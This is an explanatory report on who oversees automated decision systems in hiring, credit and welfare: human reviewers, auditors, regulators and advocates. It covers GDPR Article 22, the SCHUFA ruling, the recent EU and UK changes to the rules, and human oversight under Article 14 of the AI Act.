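# Auditors, regulators and advocates between automated decision systems and the people they affect

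## Who stands between an automated system and the people it affects?

An automated decision system is software whose score, ranking or other output decides, or strongly shapes, how an organisation treats a person. Public bodies and companies use such systems in decisions about welfare, housing, credit, immigration and employment. Lawmakers and designers have usually placed intermediaries between the system and the person it affects, so that the software does not settle these matters alone. Intermediaries are people or institutions that check, explain, correct or contest what the system does. They include an employee who can override a score, an auditor who examines the software, a regulator that can impose fines, and a lawyer or trade union that takes up a complaint.

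The definition includes software that only advises. Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a process as automated decision-making when it produces the decision directly or produces information on which a human decision-maker relies in whole or in part. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, applies its stricter standards only to solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. Colorado's legislature chose a scope between these two in 2026. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), describes a new statute on tools that "materially influence" consequential decisions about consumers, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the company xAI delays it. Loi and Spielkamp (2021), in *Towards Accountability in the Use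 of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations*, doubt that full automation is a useful boundary. They point out that software that merely calculates risk scores in criminal justice may deserve more attention than fully automated translation of company news.

The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it on people, though one organisation can do both. Colorado's statute gives developers and deployers separate duties. Developers must tell deployers about intended uses, known harmful uses, categories of training data and known limitations, according to Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026). An affected person is anyone whose treatment depends on the output, whether or not they use the system or know it exists. Users and affected people are often different groups. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022)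 gives the example of policing software, whose developers naturally put police officers' needs first, while the community whose safety is at stake may expect something else from it.

### A rejected applicant

Nadia, an invented applicant, applies to supervise a warehouse in California. The employer has bought a scoring tool from a software company. The tool gives her CV 41 points out of 100, mostly because of a two-year gap in her employment, when she was ill. Recruiters open only applications that score above 60, so Nadia receives a rejection two days later. The software company is the developer, the employer is the deployer, and Nadia, who doesn't know the tool exists, is the affected person.

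A human reviewer, someone inside the decision process who can confirm or override the system's output, could have stepped in before the rejection went out. Here, a recruiter could have read the file, seen the reason for the gap and put Nadia on the shortlist. Whether a recruiter does so depends a good deal on the employer. Loi and Spielkamp imagine a human resources employee who has applicant-rating software, poor training in its limits, little time and managers who strongly encourage her to use it. She relies on the rating in every case, even when the software is unsuitable, because she sees little alternative.

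An audit examines a system or organisation against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. An auditor would examine the tool, not Nadia's file. The auditor might submit hundreds of pairs of CVs, identical except for a career gap, and compare the scores. That could expose a pattern that no recruiter would notice from one file, but it would not reopen Nadia's application. New York City law requires a bias audit for hiring tools. In *AI Gatekeepers*, Langenbucher (2026) sorts the private suppliers of such checks into established audit and law firms, specialist newcomers such as ORCAA and BABL AI, and firms that work under public accreditation. The newcomers may know the technology better, but they do not yet have the reputation that the older firms would lose by approving a bad client.

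Regulators can enforce the law. Under California rules in force since October 2025, an employer may be breaking state law if it uses an automated system that harms applicants on the basis of a protected characteristic such as disability (California Civil Rights Council, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025). Employers must also keep their employment records, including data from the system, for at least four years, so Nadia's score should still exist if she complains to the state's Civil Rights Department next spring. In the European Union, market surveillance authorities can request documents, evaluate AI systems already on the market and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

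But Nadia has to suspect something before she can complain. An advocate is a person or group that acts for affected people, such as a legal aid lawyer, trade union, consumer body or campaign group. An advocate could help her find out that software scored her, collect similar stories from other applicants and draft the complaint. With that help she might contest the decision. Contestation is a challenge by an affected person that has a real chance of changing the outcome, so sending an email and getting a form letter back would not count.

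Auditors also differ in their relation to the organisation under examination. Raji and colleagues give the conventional division:

- In a first-party audit, a company examines its own product.
- In a second-party audit, a contractual counterparty does the work or hires someone to do it, as when Nadia's employer tests the developer's tool before buying it.
- In a third-party audit, an ostensibly independent outsider comes in specifically to conduct the examination, typically against standards fixed beforehand.

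The term "third-party auditor" has no settled definition. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes contractors working for the developer, including the big accounting firms, as second-party auditors and reserves "third-party" for organisations that have no contract with the developer. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls a hired outsider an "external" auditor, and says journalists and non-profits can be third-party auditors if the audited organisation does not hire them. From here on, "third-party auditor" is used broadly to mean any auditor outside the audited organisation, including one whom that organisation chose and pays.

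### What it takes to hold someone to account

All four intermediaries might claim to make the employer more accountable, because the term is vague. The most widely used attempt to make it precise comes from outside computing. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens (2007) examined whether the European Union's institutions suffered from accountability deficits, and complained that the term had become a dustbin for good intentions. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

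The definition excludes publication alone, since a company can post documents online without any particular body reading them or asking about them. It also excludes consultation beforehand, because accountability in this sense concerns past conduct. Bovens insists that the definition include the possibility of consequences, which separates being held to account from handing over information without risk. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish and still obtain redress for people, and a forum may also reward an actor or veto its decision. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. A public audit office can expose waste that it has no power to stop, and leave parliament to press the minister.

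Cobbe and colleagues apply this scheme to algorithmic systems and warn that different actors will answer for different parts of the process, from commissioning the software to dealing with its effects. In Nadia's case, the steps are roughly as follows.

| Intermediary | Explanation | Questioning | Judgement | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Sees the score and any documentation from the developer | Can query the score, given time and training | Judges a single application | Can change that one decision |
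| Auditor | Receives what the contract or the law provides | Can test the tool and question staff | Reports a conclusion against criteria | Usually leaves them to others |
| Regulator | Can demand documents | Can investigate | Decides whether the employer broke the rules | Can impose them where the law allows |
| Advocate | Depends on disclosure, or on a body that can compel it | Can press questions in public or in a legal case | Can criticise, without binding anyone | Can bring bad publicity, or take the case to a court or regulator |

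The regulator comes closest to being a complete forum, at least formally and within the limits of the law it enforces. The reviewer fits worst. A recruiter works for the employer, so when Nadia asks for an explanation, the recruiter belongs to the actor and can hardly serve as her forum. The recruiter may not have much to explain, either. Loi and Spielkamp's employee can truthfully say that she had a list to rank and that the software seemed the best way to do it fairly. They argue that no reasonable listener should be satisfied with this, because she does not understand why the software produced that ranking or that she should not have used it for that post. Her manager, who set the deadlines, owes the rejected candidate no explanation, and the developer may owe none either. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that an outsider cannot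 tell whom to hold responsible.

Either accountability or contestation can also succeed without the other. The regulator might fine the employer a year later while Nadia stays unemployed, or the recruiter might reinstate her without anyone asking why the tool penalises illness.

### Regulators, intermediaries and targets

Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal (2017), in *Introducing regulatory intermediaries*, add a third party to the account scholars usually gave of regulation, in which a regulator makes rules to change a target's behaviour. They set out the resulting regulator-intermediary-target model in *Theorizing Regulatory Intermediaries* (2017). The state agency is the regulator, the employer or developer is the target, and the intermediary is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to affect the target's behaviour. This is a narrower meaning of "intermediary" than the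 one in Nadia's story. An accredited auditor is the obvious example, but intermediaries can also be unofficial. *Exploring the formal and informal roles of regulatory intermediaries* (Brès, Mena and Salles-Djelic, 2019) includes advocacy and activist groups among those who help to enforce official rules without a mandate to do so.

Regulators use intermediaries for capacities that they lack or would find expensive to build, such as operational reach and expertise. The US Food and Drug Administration has too few inspectors to cover food imports, so it supplements them with private auditors and empowers other private bodies to accredit those auditors. Overseeing a hiring tool would take people who can test a statistical model and also know what the discrimination statute forbids. Intermediaries can also provide independence and legitimacy, since companies and the public may trust a neutral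 body's verdict more readily than an agency's. But that independence can be partial, because an auditor that is formally separate from the company may still rely on it for fees or for the appointment itself.

Companies have their own reasons to want an intermediary. It can translate a vague duty into steps that a software team can follow, and a credible certificate may win customers. A regulator that cannot tell careful firms from careless ones may have to put the same burdens on both, so a careful firm gains from an auditor who can show the difference. Other companies want a friendly intermediary that does just enough to keep stricter rules away, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which motive a company has.

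The European Union's AI Act requires the three-party arrangement for some of the systems it classes as high-risk. National authorities designate assessment bodies as "notified bodies". The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that these must be independent of both the provider and the operator of the system they assess. Member states were still choosing them when Langenbucher wrote in May 2026.

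Capture occurs when a checking body comes to serve those it checks. The classic case is a regulator controlled by an industry, and adding an intermediary creates more opportunities for capture. If the target pays for its own audit and can choose among competing auditors, it need only win over one of them, and it can threaten to switch to another. Capture may then affect the rules themselves. A regulator that learns from its auditors how the rules work in practice will tend to revise them on the auditors' advice, and a captured auditor will recommend changes that suit the client. Intermediaries also pursue interests unrelated to the target. Inspection firms prefer "desk audits" of documents to field visits, which cost more, and they urge regulators to write rules that an auditor can check on paper.

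In 2012 fire swept through a factory in Karachi that accredited private auditors had recently certified. The certificate was worthless as an assurance of safety, but that alone does not prove the auditors were captured, since an incompetent inspection could have produced the same certificate. Adding an intermediary can also make capture harder, because the regulated party then has to win over two bodies that can watch each other. Much depends on how the intermediary gets the job, and *Enriching the RIT framework* (Abbott, Levi-Faur and Snidal, 2017) puts particular weight on who selects it.

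### The missing link to the affected person

Nadia is a beneficiary, one of the people whose interests the rules exist to protect, but she isn't one of the model's three named parties. In *The role of beneficiaries in transnational regulatory processes*, Koenig-Archibugi and Macdonald (2017) argue for treating beneficiaries as a fourth category of actor, because it matters whether and how a scheme includes them. Schemes often barely include them. The regulator deals with the auditor and the auditor deals with the company, and this arrangement doesn't require anyone to speak to an applicant.

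The best evidence that this matters comes from factories. *Does it matter if beneficiaries participate in transnational non-state regulation?* (Risk&Regulation, 2016), by the same two scholars, discusses the Fair Labor Association, a private scheme that monitors working conditions. Many of its intended beneficiaries do not know it exists. The article draws on Mark Anner's study of all 805 factory audits the association conducted between 2002 and 2010. Violations of freedom of association, the right to organise, made up 5 percent of the violations auditors found, but a third of those in complaints that outsiders, such as workers' representatives, brought to the association. The Worker Rights Consortium, which encourages workers to complain and then investigates, was six times more likely than the association to find such violations.

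These numbers do not measure how much the auditors missed, because people complain about what troubles them most and factories that attract complaints are probably not typical. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. A straightforward explanation for at least part of it is that an auditor with a checklist can verify wages and fire exits more easily than whether workers are afraid to join a union. A hiring audit could go wrong in the same way. If its criteria cover only differences in scores between men and women and between racial groups, the tool could pass every year while marking down people who have been ill, and the auditor would have no occasion to hear from Nadia.

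## Why have lawmakers refused to let machines decide about people alone?

Nadia's employer rejected her because of a score, without anyone reading her file. If she had applied for the same job in Germany, the rejection would probably have been unlawful unless one of three exceptions applied. European data protection law starts from the position that software alone should not make decisions that seriously affect a person. Lawmakers reached that position gradually, starting from a concern about files.

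### From computer files to Article 22

In 1973 an advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare published *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*. The committee thought computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. It proposed a code of fair information practice that would ban secret systems of personal records and let people find out what a record held about them, correct it, and stop an organisation from using it for a new purpose without their consent. Congress wrote much of this into the Privacy Act of 1974, which binds federal agencies. The code gave people some control over the records used to make decisions about them, but it did not stop a computer from making those decisions.

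France's data protection law of January 1978 went further. When a decision involved assessing someone's behaviour, courts could not base it on automated processing that defined the person's profile or personality. Public bodies and companies could use such a profile, but not as their only basis. The law also gave people a right to know and contest the information and reasoning in automated processing when someone used the results against them.

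The European Union took up the French idea in Article 15 of its 1995 Data Protection Directive, which gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of matters such as creditworthiness or performance at work. The European Commission had argued in 1992 that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility. Article 15 didn't quite address this worry, because it applied only where no human took part in the decision, and a company could escape it by adding a nominal human step. Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave (2017), in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling*, judged that authorities had rarely enforced the article and that organisations could easily get round it.

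### What Article 22 forbids

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive in May 2018, and Article 22 replaced Article 15. It applies when three conditions hold together: there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruiting online without any human intervention. An organisation may take such a decision only if

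- the decision is necessary for entering into or performing a contract with the person,
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards, or
- the person has given explicit consent.

An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin. The organisation must also tell people that it uses automated decision-making and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

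The wording of Article 22, a "right not to be subject" to something, could mean either a right that a person has to claim or a ban. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had its first opportunity to interpret the article in December 2023, as Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023) points out. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU called the provision a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it.

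The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman, called OQ in the judgment, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint, and she went to court.

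SCHUFA knew how it had calculated OQ's score but argued that only the lender had made a decision. On that view, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone, because the lender generally would not know how the score was calculated. The CJEU closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases when the applicant had a poor score. In those circumstances, an agency may calculate the score only under one of the three exceptions and with the safeguards that go with it.

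It remains uncertain how heavily a client must rely on a score for the ruling to apply. The ruling covers a client that refuses people with poor scores in almost all cases, but it may well not cover a bank that treats the score as one factor among several. This uncertainty hardly matters in the German version of Nadia's case, because no recruiter opens a file that scores below 60. The employer might try the contract exception instead. Europe's data protection authorities accept in their guidance that a business with an exceptionally high volume of applications may need software to sift out the irrelevant ones. An employer with two hundred applicants would find it harder to argue that it needs such software.

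### The arguments for a human decision

Many people feel that someone who stands to lose a job or a home deserves to be considered as an individual. SCHUFA's method conflicts with this fairly directly, since it puts a person in a group with similar characteristics and predicts that she will behave as the others did. Frederick Schauer argued in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003) that human judgement generalises too. A recruiter who distrusts career gaps also judges Nadia by what he believes about other people, and probably from a smaller sample. An objection to generalising would therefore apply to almost every decision, including those made by people.

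A better version of the argument is that a decision should take account of whatever matters in the case, including things the form's designers did not foresee. Reuben Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in Algorithmic Loops*, calls this individual justice and argues that it may need human judgement, which would make decisions somewhat less consistent. This is a strong objection to a formula with thirty fixed inputs and no place to enter a stay in hospital. It is weaker against current language models, which can take account of an illness described in a covering letter, provided that the employer asks for the letter and has checked how the model treats such explanations.

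People who want a human to decide may partly want a careful decision. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia (2022) asked people to rate the fairness of legal proceedings before human and AI judges. Participants thought the human judge was fairer. The gap seemed to come more from beliefs about accuracy and thoroughness than from doubts about having a voice, and it narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could interpret. Ratings of imaginary cases are weak evidence of what people with a real claim at stake would think, but they suggest that the preference for a human could fade as systems improve.

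Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson (2019) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* that in a democracy, the people who judge should themselves be liable to judgement. Software can't meet that condition, because it could never stand trial as a judge could, and making it more accurate wouldn't change this. The argument is most persuasive for criminal sentencing, but seems weak for a parking fine or a recruiter skimming CVs.

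#### Challenge

To contest a decision, a person has to know about it, get usable reasons and reach somebody who can change it. None of this requires a human to make the original decision. US credit law lets a lender score and refuse applicants automatically, but the lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal. The CJEU took a similar approach in 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit agency. A customer was refused a mobile phone contract because of the agency's assessment. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough.

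So the need for challenge supports a right of appeal more clearly than a ban on automated first decisions. That need doesn't shrink much as systems get better. Suppose a system refuses 10,000 people and is wrong about 1,000 of them. Half of the wrongly refused complain, and so do 5 percent of the others. That makes 500 justified complaints and 450 unjustified ones, and a reviewer will soon learn to take complaints seriously. Now suppose a better system also refuses 10,000 people but is wrong about only 100. At the same rates, there are 50 justified complaints and 495 unjustified ones. Far fewer people are wrongly refused, but the reviewer now sees about ten unjustified complaints for each justified one and may stop reading carefully. The figures are invented, and the effect depends on who complains. Still, someone misjudged by a very accurate system may find it particularly hard to get anyone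 to believe her.

#### Answering for the machine

Nobody can fine a scoring tool or imprison it, and it has no reputation to lose. In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that we hold people responsible for a machine because they control it, meaning they can know what it will do and influence it. But machines that learn during operation change the rules they act by, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict their behaviour, even in principle. Blaming either would therefore be unjust. He concluded that society must give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

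In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Deborah Johnson (2015) denied that the responsibility gap is inevitable. People decide who is responsible for a technology, and they can refuse to release one that nobody will answer for. Someone who uses a system on other people, knowing it is unpredictable, has also made a choice. The law can assign responsibility more easily than moral philosophy can, because it can make an organisation pay without proof that any individual was at fault. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected Air Canada's suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for its own wrong advice about a refund, and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

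Matthias's argument also doesn't apply well to many scoring tools. The tool that rejected Nadia may have learned its weights from past data, but the developer could freeze and test them before selling it. When nobody answers for such a tool, the usual cause is the more ordinary problem of many hands, as in OQ's case. Better accuracy reduces the number of harms but doesn't settle who answers for those that remain. A human signature on each decision doesn't settle it either if the person signing doesn't know how the tool works.

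#### Unusual cases

Statistical systems learn from past cases and tend to do worst on cases with few similar examples in their data. A high average score can hide this. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard illustration in 1954. A formula predicts that a man will almost certainly go to the cinema tonight, but an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg should overrule it.

Meehl thought, however, that clinicians saw exceptions like the broken leg far too often. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) reviewed 136 studies that compared expert judgement with a formula or other fixed procedure, mostly in medicine and psychology. The mechanical method was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It did substantially better in a third to almost a half of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in at most 16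 percent. A person who catches exceptions that the system misses can still make more mistakes overall by seeing exceptions where there are none. The argument that people catch exceptions depends more on the state of technology than any other argument for a human decision, and systems that can read a whole file have already weakened it.

#### Public power

A benefits officer may stop a payment because a statute gives that power to her office. Software holds no office, so on this view a state that lets it decide has given public power to something nobody appointed, however good its decisions are.

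Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argue in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that US constitutional law can accommodate automated government decisions, because officials still choose the goal that the algorithm pursues and so have not given their power away. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council allowed fully automated administrative decisions, but barred public bodies from relying solely on algorithms that can revise their own rules without the body's control and validation. That condition comes close to answering Matthias, since it excludes the machines he had in mind.

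Requiring a human to make the decision can also hurt the people the requirement is meant to protect. In 2014 the Australian tax office sent a taxpayer named Pintarich a computer-generated letter that appeared to settle his debt for a lump sum. He paid, and the office later asked for more interest. In 2018 a majority of the Full Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching one. The office was therefore not bound by the letter.

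Accuracy is irrelevant to this argument, because even a perfect system would have no authority until a legislature granted it, and a legislature could also grant it to a mediocre system. The argument also does not apply to Nadia, whose employer exercises no public power.

### The case against a right to a human decision

The strongest evidence on the other side concerns how people decide when left to themselves. *Refugee Roulette*, by Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag (2007), reports that one judge in the Miami immigration court granted asylum to 5 percent of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88 percent. Differences between the cases could hardly explain that gap. For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 of the largest US employers.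 Applicants with distinctively Black names were 2.1 percentage points less likely to hear back than those with distinctively white names.

Software might make better decisions than people do. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained an algorithm on New York City bail cases, where a judge must predict whether a defendant will fail to appear in court. In a simulation, ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent with no more people in jail, or cut the jail population by up to 41.9 percent with no more crime. Nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so the researchers used differences between strict and lenient judges to check the estimate. Judges may also pursue aims that the algorithm left out. Even so, requiring a human decision may keep some people in jail for no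 good reason.

Automation has other advantages. Investigators can test a tool with paired CVs far more cleanly than they can test a recruiter. A developer can correct a fault once for all users, whereas retraining thousands of officials is slow. Delay also harms people, and a claimant who waits three months for a caseworker may prefer an automated answer today with a right of appeal.

Aziz Huq's *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) makes the fullest legal case against a general right to have a human decide. Huq considers four possible justifications for such a right: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in participating and receiving reasons, the demand that the state act in a reasoned and individual way, and harmful side effects on others. He concludes that none supports it. He thinks the proper limits come from what predictive tools can technically do, and within those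 limits he would give people a court-enforceable right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". Coglianese and Lehr reach a compatible conclusion about fair procedure, because US courts weigh the individual's interest, the risk of error and the burden on government, and an accurate, cheap system does well on that test.

Much of this is convincing, but the comparison is often between real people and a tool at its best. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Julia Dressel and Hany Farid, 2018) tested COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts had used for years. COMPAS predicted reoffending correctly about 65 percent of the time, roughly as well as people recruited online who had read a short description of each defendant. Today's systems are far more capable, but a deployer can still buy an old or unsuitable system, and the person rejected by it cannot tell that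 the deployer has.

Human inconsistency also gives people second chances, a benefit that averages don't show. If one recruiter dislikes career gaps, Nadia can apply elsewhere and meet another who doesn't mind them. If every warehouse in the state uses the same tool, she gets 41 points everywhere. *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (Creel and Hellman, 2022) argues that this kind of systematic exclusion is the real wrong in arbitrary algorithms. However, Nadia would also get a second chance if warehouses used several different tools instead of human recruiters.

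The arguments that would still hold if the technology improved therefore support requiring a legal basis when the state decides, an organisation that must answer for the result, and a way for someone like Nadia to reach a human with the power to change it. They do not support requiring a person behind each decision, except perhaps in criminal punishment, if Brennan-Marquez and Henderson are right about who should judge. Recent legislation has moved towards this position, though lawmakers have not always secured the protections that would justify it.

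### The recent loosening

Germany has been relatively careful in allowing automated decisions. Since 2017 its tax offices may issue assessments entirely by computer, unless there is reason for an official to handle the case. A taxpayer can supply that reason by writing in a designated field of the tax return, so that an official considers her case before the decision and she doesn't have to appeal afterwards. The system that picks out risky returns must also send officials a sufficient random sample for full examination. For other administrative decisions, Germany's general procedure law allows full automation only where a statute permits it and the authority has no discretion or margin of judgement. Those conditions could allow a computer to calculate tax on declared income, but not to decide whether a parent is neglecting a child.

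The United Kingdom loosened its rule much more broadly. It had kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with provisions that took effect in February 2026. Organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions for most significant automated decisions and can generally rely on any ordinary legal ground for processing data, including their own legitimate interests. But they must tell people about such decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictive approach still applies to sensitive data.

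The Act counts a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which should make it harder to escape the rules with a token signature. But the protection now mostly applies after the decision, and the affected person has to ask for it. A British employer could reject Nadia because of her score, tell her so and wait to see whether she objects. She might say that the tool had used health data, which would trigger the stricter rule. The employer would answer that a gap in a CV does not count as health data.

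The EU may partly follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, with a promised saving of 5 billion euros by 2029 (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The proposed version of Article 22 kept the three exceptions but presented them as the cases in which solely automated decisions are allowed. *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), by AK Europa, the Austrian Chamber of Labour's Brussels office, called this a move away from the general ban, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected on similar grounds. The new wording alone might have changed little, because the CJEU already reads the article as a ban with three exceptions.

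The contract exception matters more. An organisation must now show that automation is necessary, and under the data protection authorities' guidance it is not necessary if a less intrusive method would work as well. Under the Commission's draft, automation could count as necessary even if a human could have made the decision. Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of EDRi argued in Vorniceanu (2026), *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, that a company could then justify automation simply because its business model depends on it. An employer with two hundred applicants would have a far better chance of relying on the exception than it has now.

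Member states left the change to Article 22 out of their first compromise draft, an omission that EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* welcomed, but they restored part of it in the second. An explanatory note of April 2026, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), said that the text preserved the prohibition with limited exemptions. But a recital, an explanatory paragraph that precedes the articles of an EU law, would make clear that an automated decision can count as necessary even if a human could also make it. The May draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), kept that clarification. A recital does not bind as an article does, but courts use recitals to interpret the articles, so this one could still widen the exception.

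The package also affects how people find out about automated decisions. The same May draft would let an organisation refuse a request for personal data, or charge for it, if it could show that the person had abusive intent. Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports the view in a European Trade Union Institute study that the Commission's proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. The Commission made the proposal without a full impact assessment.

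The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (Council of the EU, 2026). Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it. Negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expected in February 2027. At the end of 2026, the text of Article 22 is therefore unchanged since 2018, and the CJEU's interpretation of it in OQ's case still applies.

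## Does a human reviewer inside the decision protect the person?

Article 22 stops applying once a human takes a meaningful part in a decision, so an employer can avoid it by having a recruiter review the score before sending a rejection. Whether this helps Nadia depends on what the recruiter can notice and change. Experiments often find that reviewers do this job badly, although lawmakers have mostly assumed they do it well. Some studies of experienced staff at work are more encouraging.

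### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer may be there to catch errors, weigh circumstances the system doesn't account for, explain the decision to the affected person, or take responsibility for the result.

To catch an error, a reviewer needs information besides the score, and time to look at it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft guide for organisations, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would quickly recognise as a typing mistake. Software may also draw the wrong conclusion from an empty address field when someone's address is legally protected. A reviewer who sees only a red warning and a number can't spot either problem.

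Weighing circumstances means considering facts from outside the system, and sometimes contacting the person. In one of the guide's examples, an algorithm marks a warehouse worker as an underperformer because he clocked in late, and the reviewer notices that he had a dentist's appointment that day. Nadia's recruiter would have to phone her to ask about the two-year gap, and she might have to discuss an illness she would rather keep private.

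A reviewer who has to give reasons must know roughly how the tool reaches its results and how often it is wrong. She may also have to defend a judgement that is harder to put into words than a score. The guide gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate lacks leadership qualities but starts to doubt this because software gave the candidate's cover letter a 9.

Reviewers can take responsibility for a decision only if they have the power to override the system's output, in practice as well as on paper. A manager may see that a performance alert concerns the wrong employee but be unable to correct it because nobody has told her how. Reviewers must also be confident that overriding the system won't get them into trouble. Otherwise they will tend to accept its output, and they may still be blamed when it is wrong.

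Poland's job centres lacked most of these conditions. Between 2014 and 2019 they used software that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support each person could get. Advisers could change the category. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, reports in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that advisers had too much work, too little training and no clear rules on when to override the software, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. According to the Dutch Data Protection Authority, a handbook stated that the system recorded every change, and a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check and they would have to explain themselves. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, reported that advisers changed fewer than 1 in 100 of the software's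 decisions.

### Article 14 and its new dates

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, deals with human oversight in Article 14. The article covers the systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. It applies to software that only advises as well as to software that decides. The developer must design the system so that the people who oversee it can, as far as appropriate:

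- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when they should question it,
- interpret its output correctly,
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output, and
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

The Act also requires deployers to give this work to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but nobody generally has to read each file. An employer might comply by having a trained person watch the tool's overall results and step in when something looks wrong, which would do little to protect Nadia. When software identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces, two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses.

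These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus came into force a few days earlier and delayed them. It is part of the same simplification drive as the proposed changes to the GDPR. The National Law Review (2026) reports that the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment and credit assessment, will now apply from 2 December 2027. AI built into regulated products such as medical devices has until 2 August 2028. Caroli (2026) explains in *What the EU AI Omnibus Deal Changes for the AI Act* that the technical standards for companies were not ready, and that the core requirements remain the same in substance. Lawmakers softened a general duty to make staff competent in AI, but according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the people who oversee high-risk systems must still have the necessary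 competence.

The delay may permanently exempt some systems. The Act doesn't apply retroactively, so a system already on the market when the rules begin generally has to comply only if someone significantly modifies it. Soares (2026) reported this concern in *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* in April, while the amendment was still under negotiation. Caroli, who had helped negotiate the original Act, told her that a hiring system marketed before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. If so, a developer who sells a scoring tool to German employers in November 2027 might never have to build in the human oversight that Article 14 requires.

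### Automation bias

Article 14 is unusual in mentioning automation bias. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies on how people should oversee government algorithms, including laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, and 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion. The other seven asked for "meaningful" human input without defining the term. No policy required an agency to test how people would work with an algorithm before using it.

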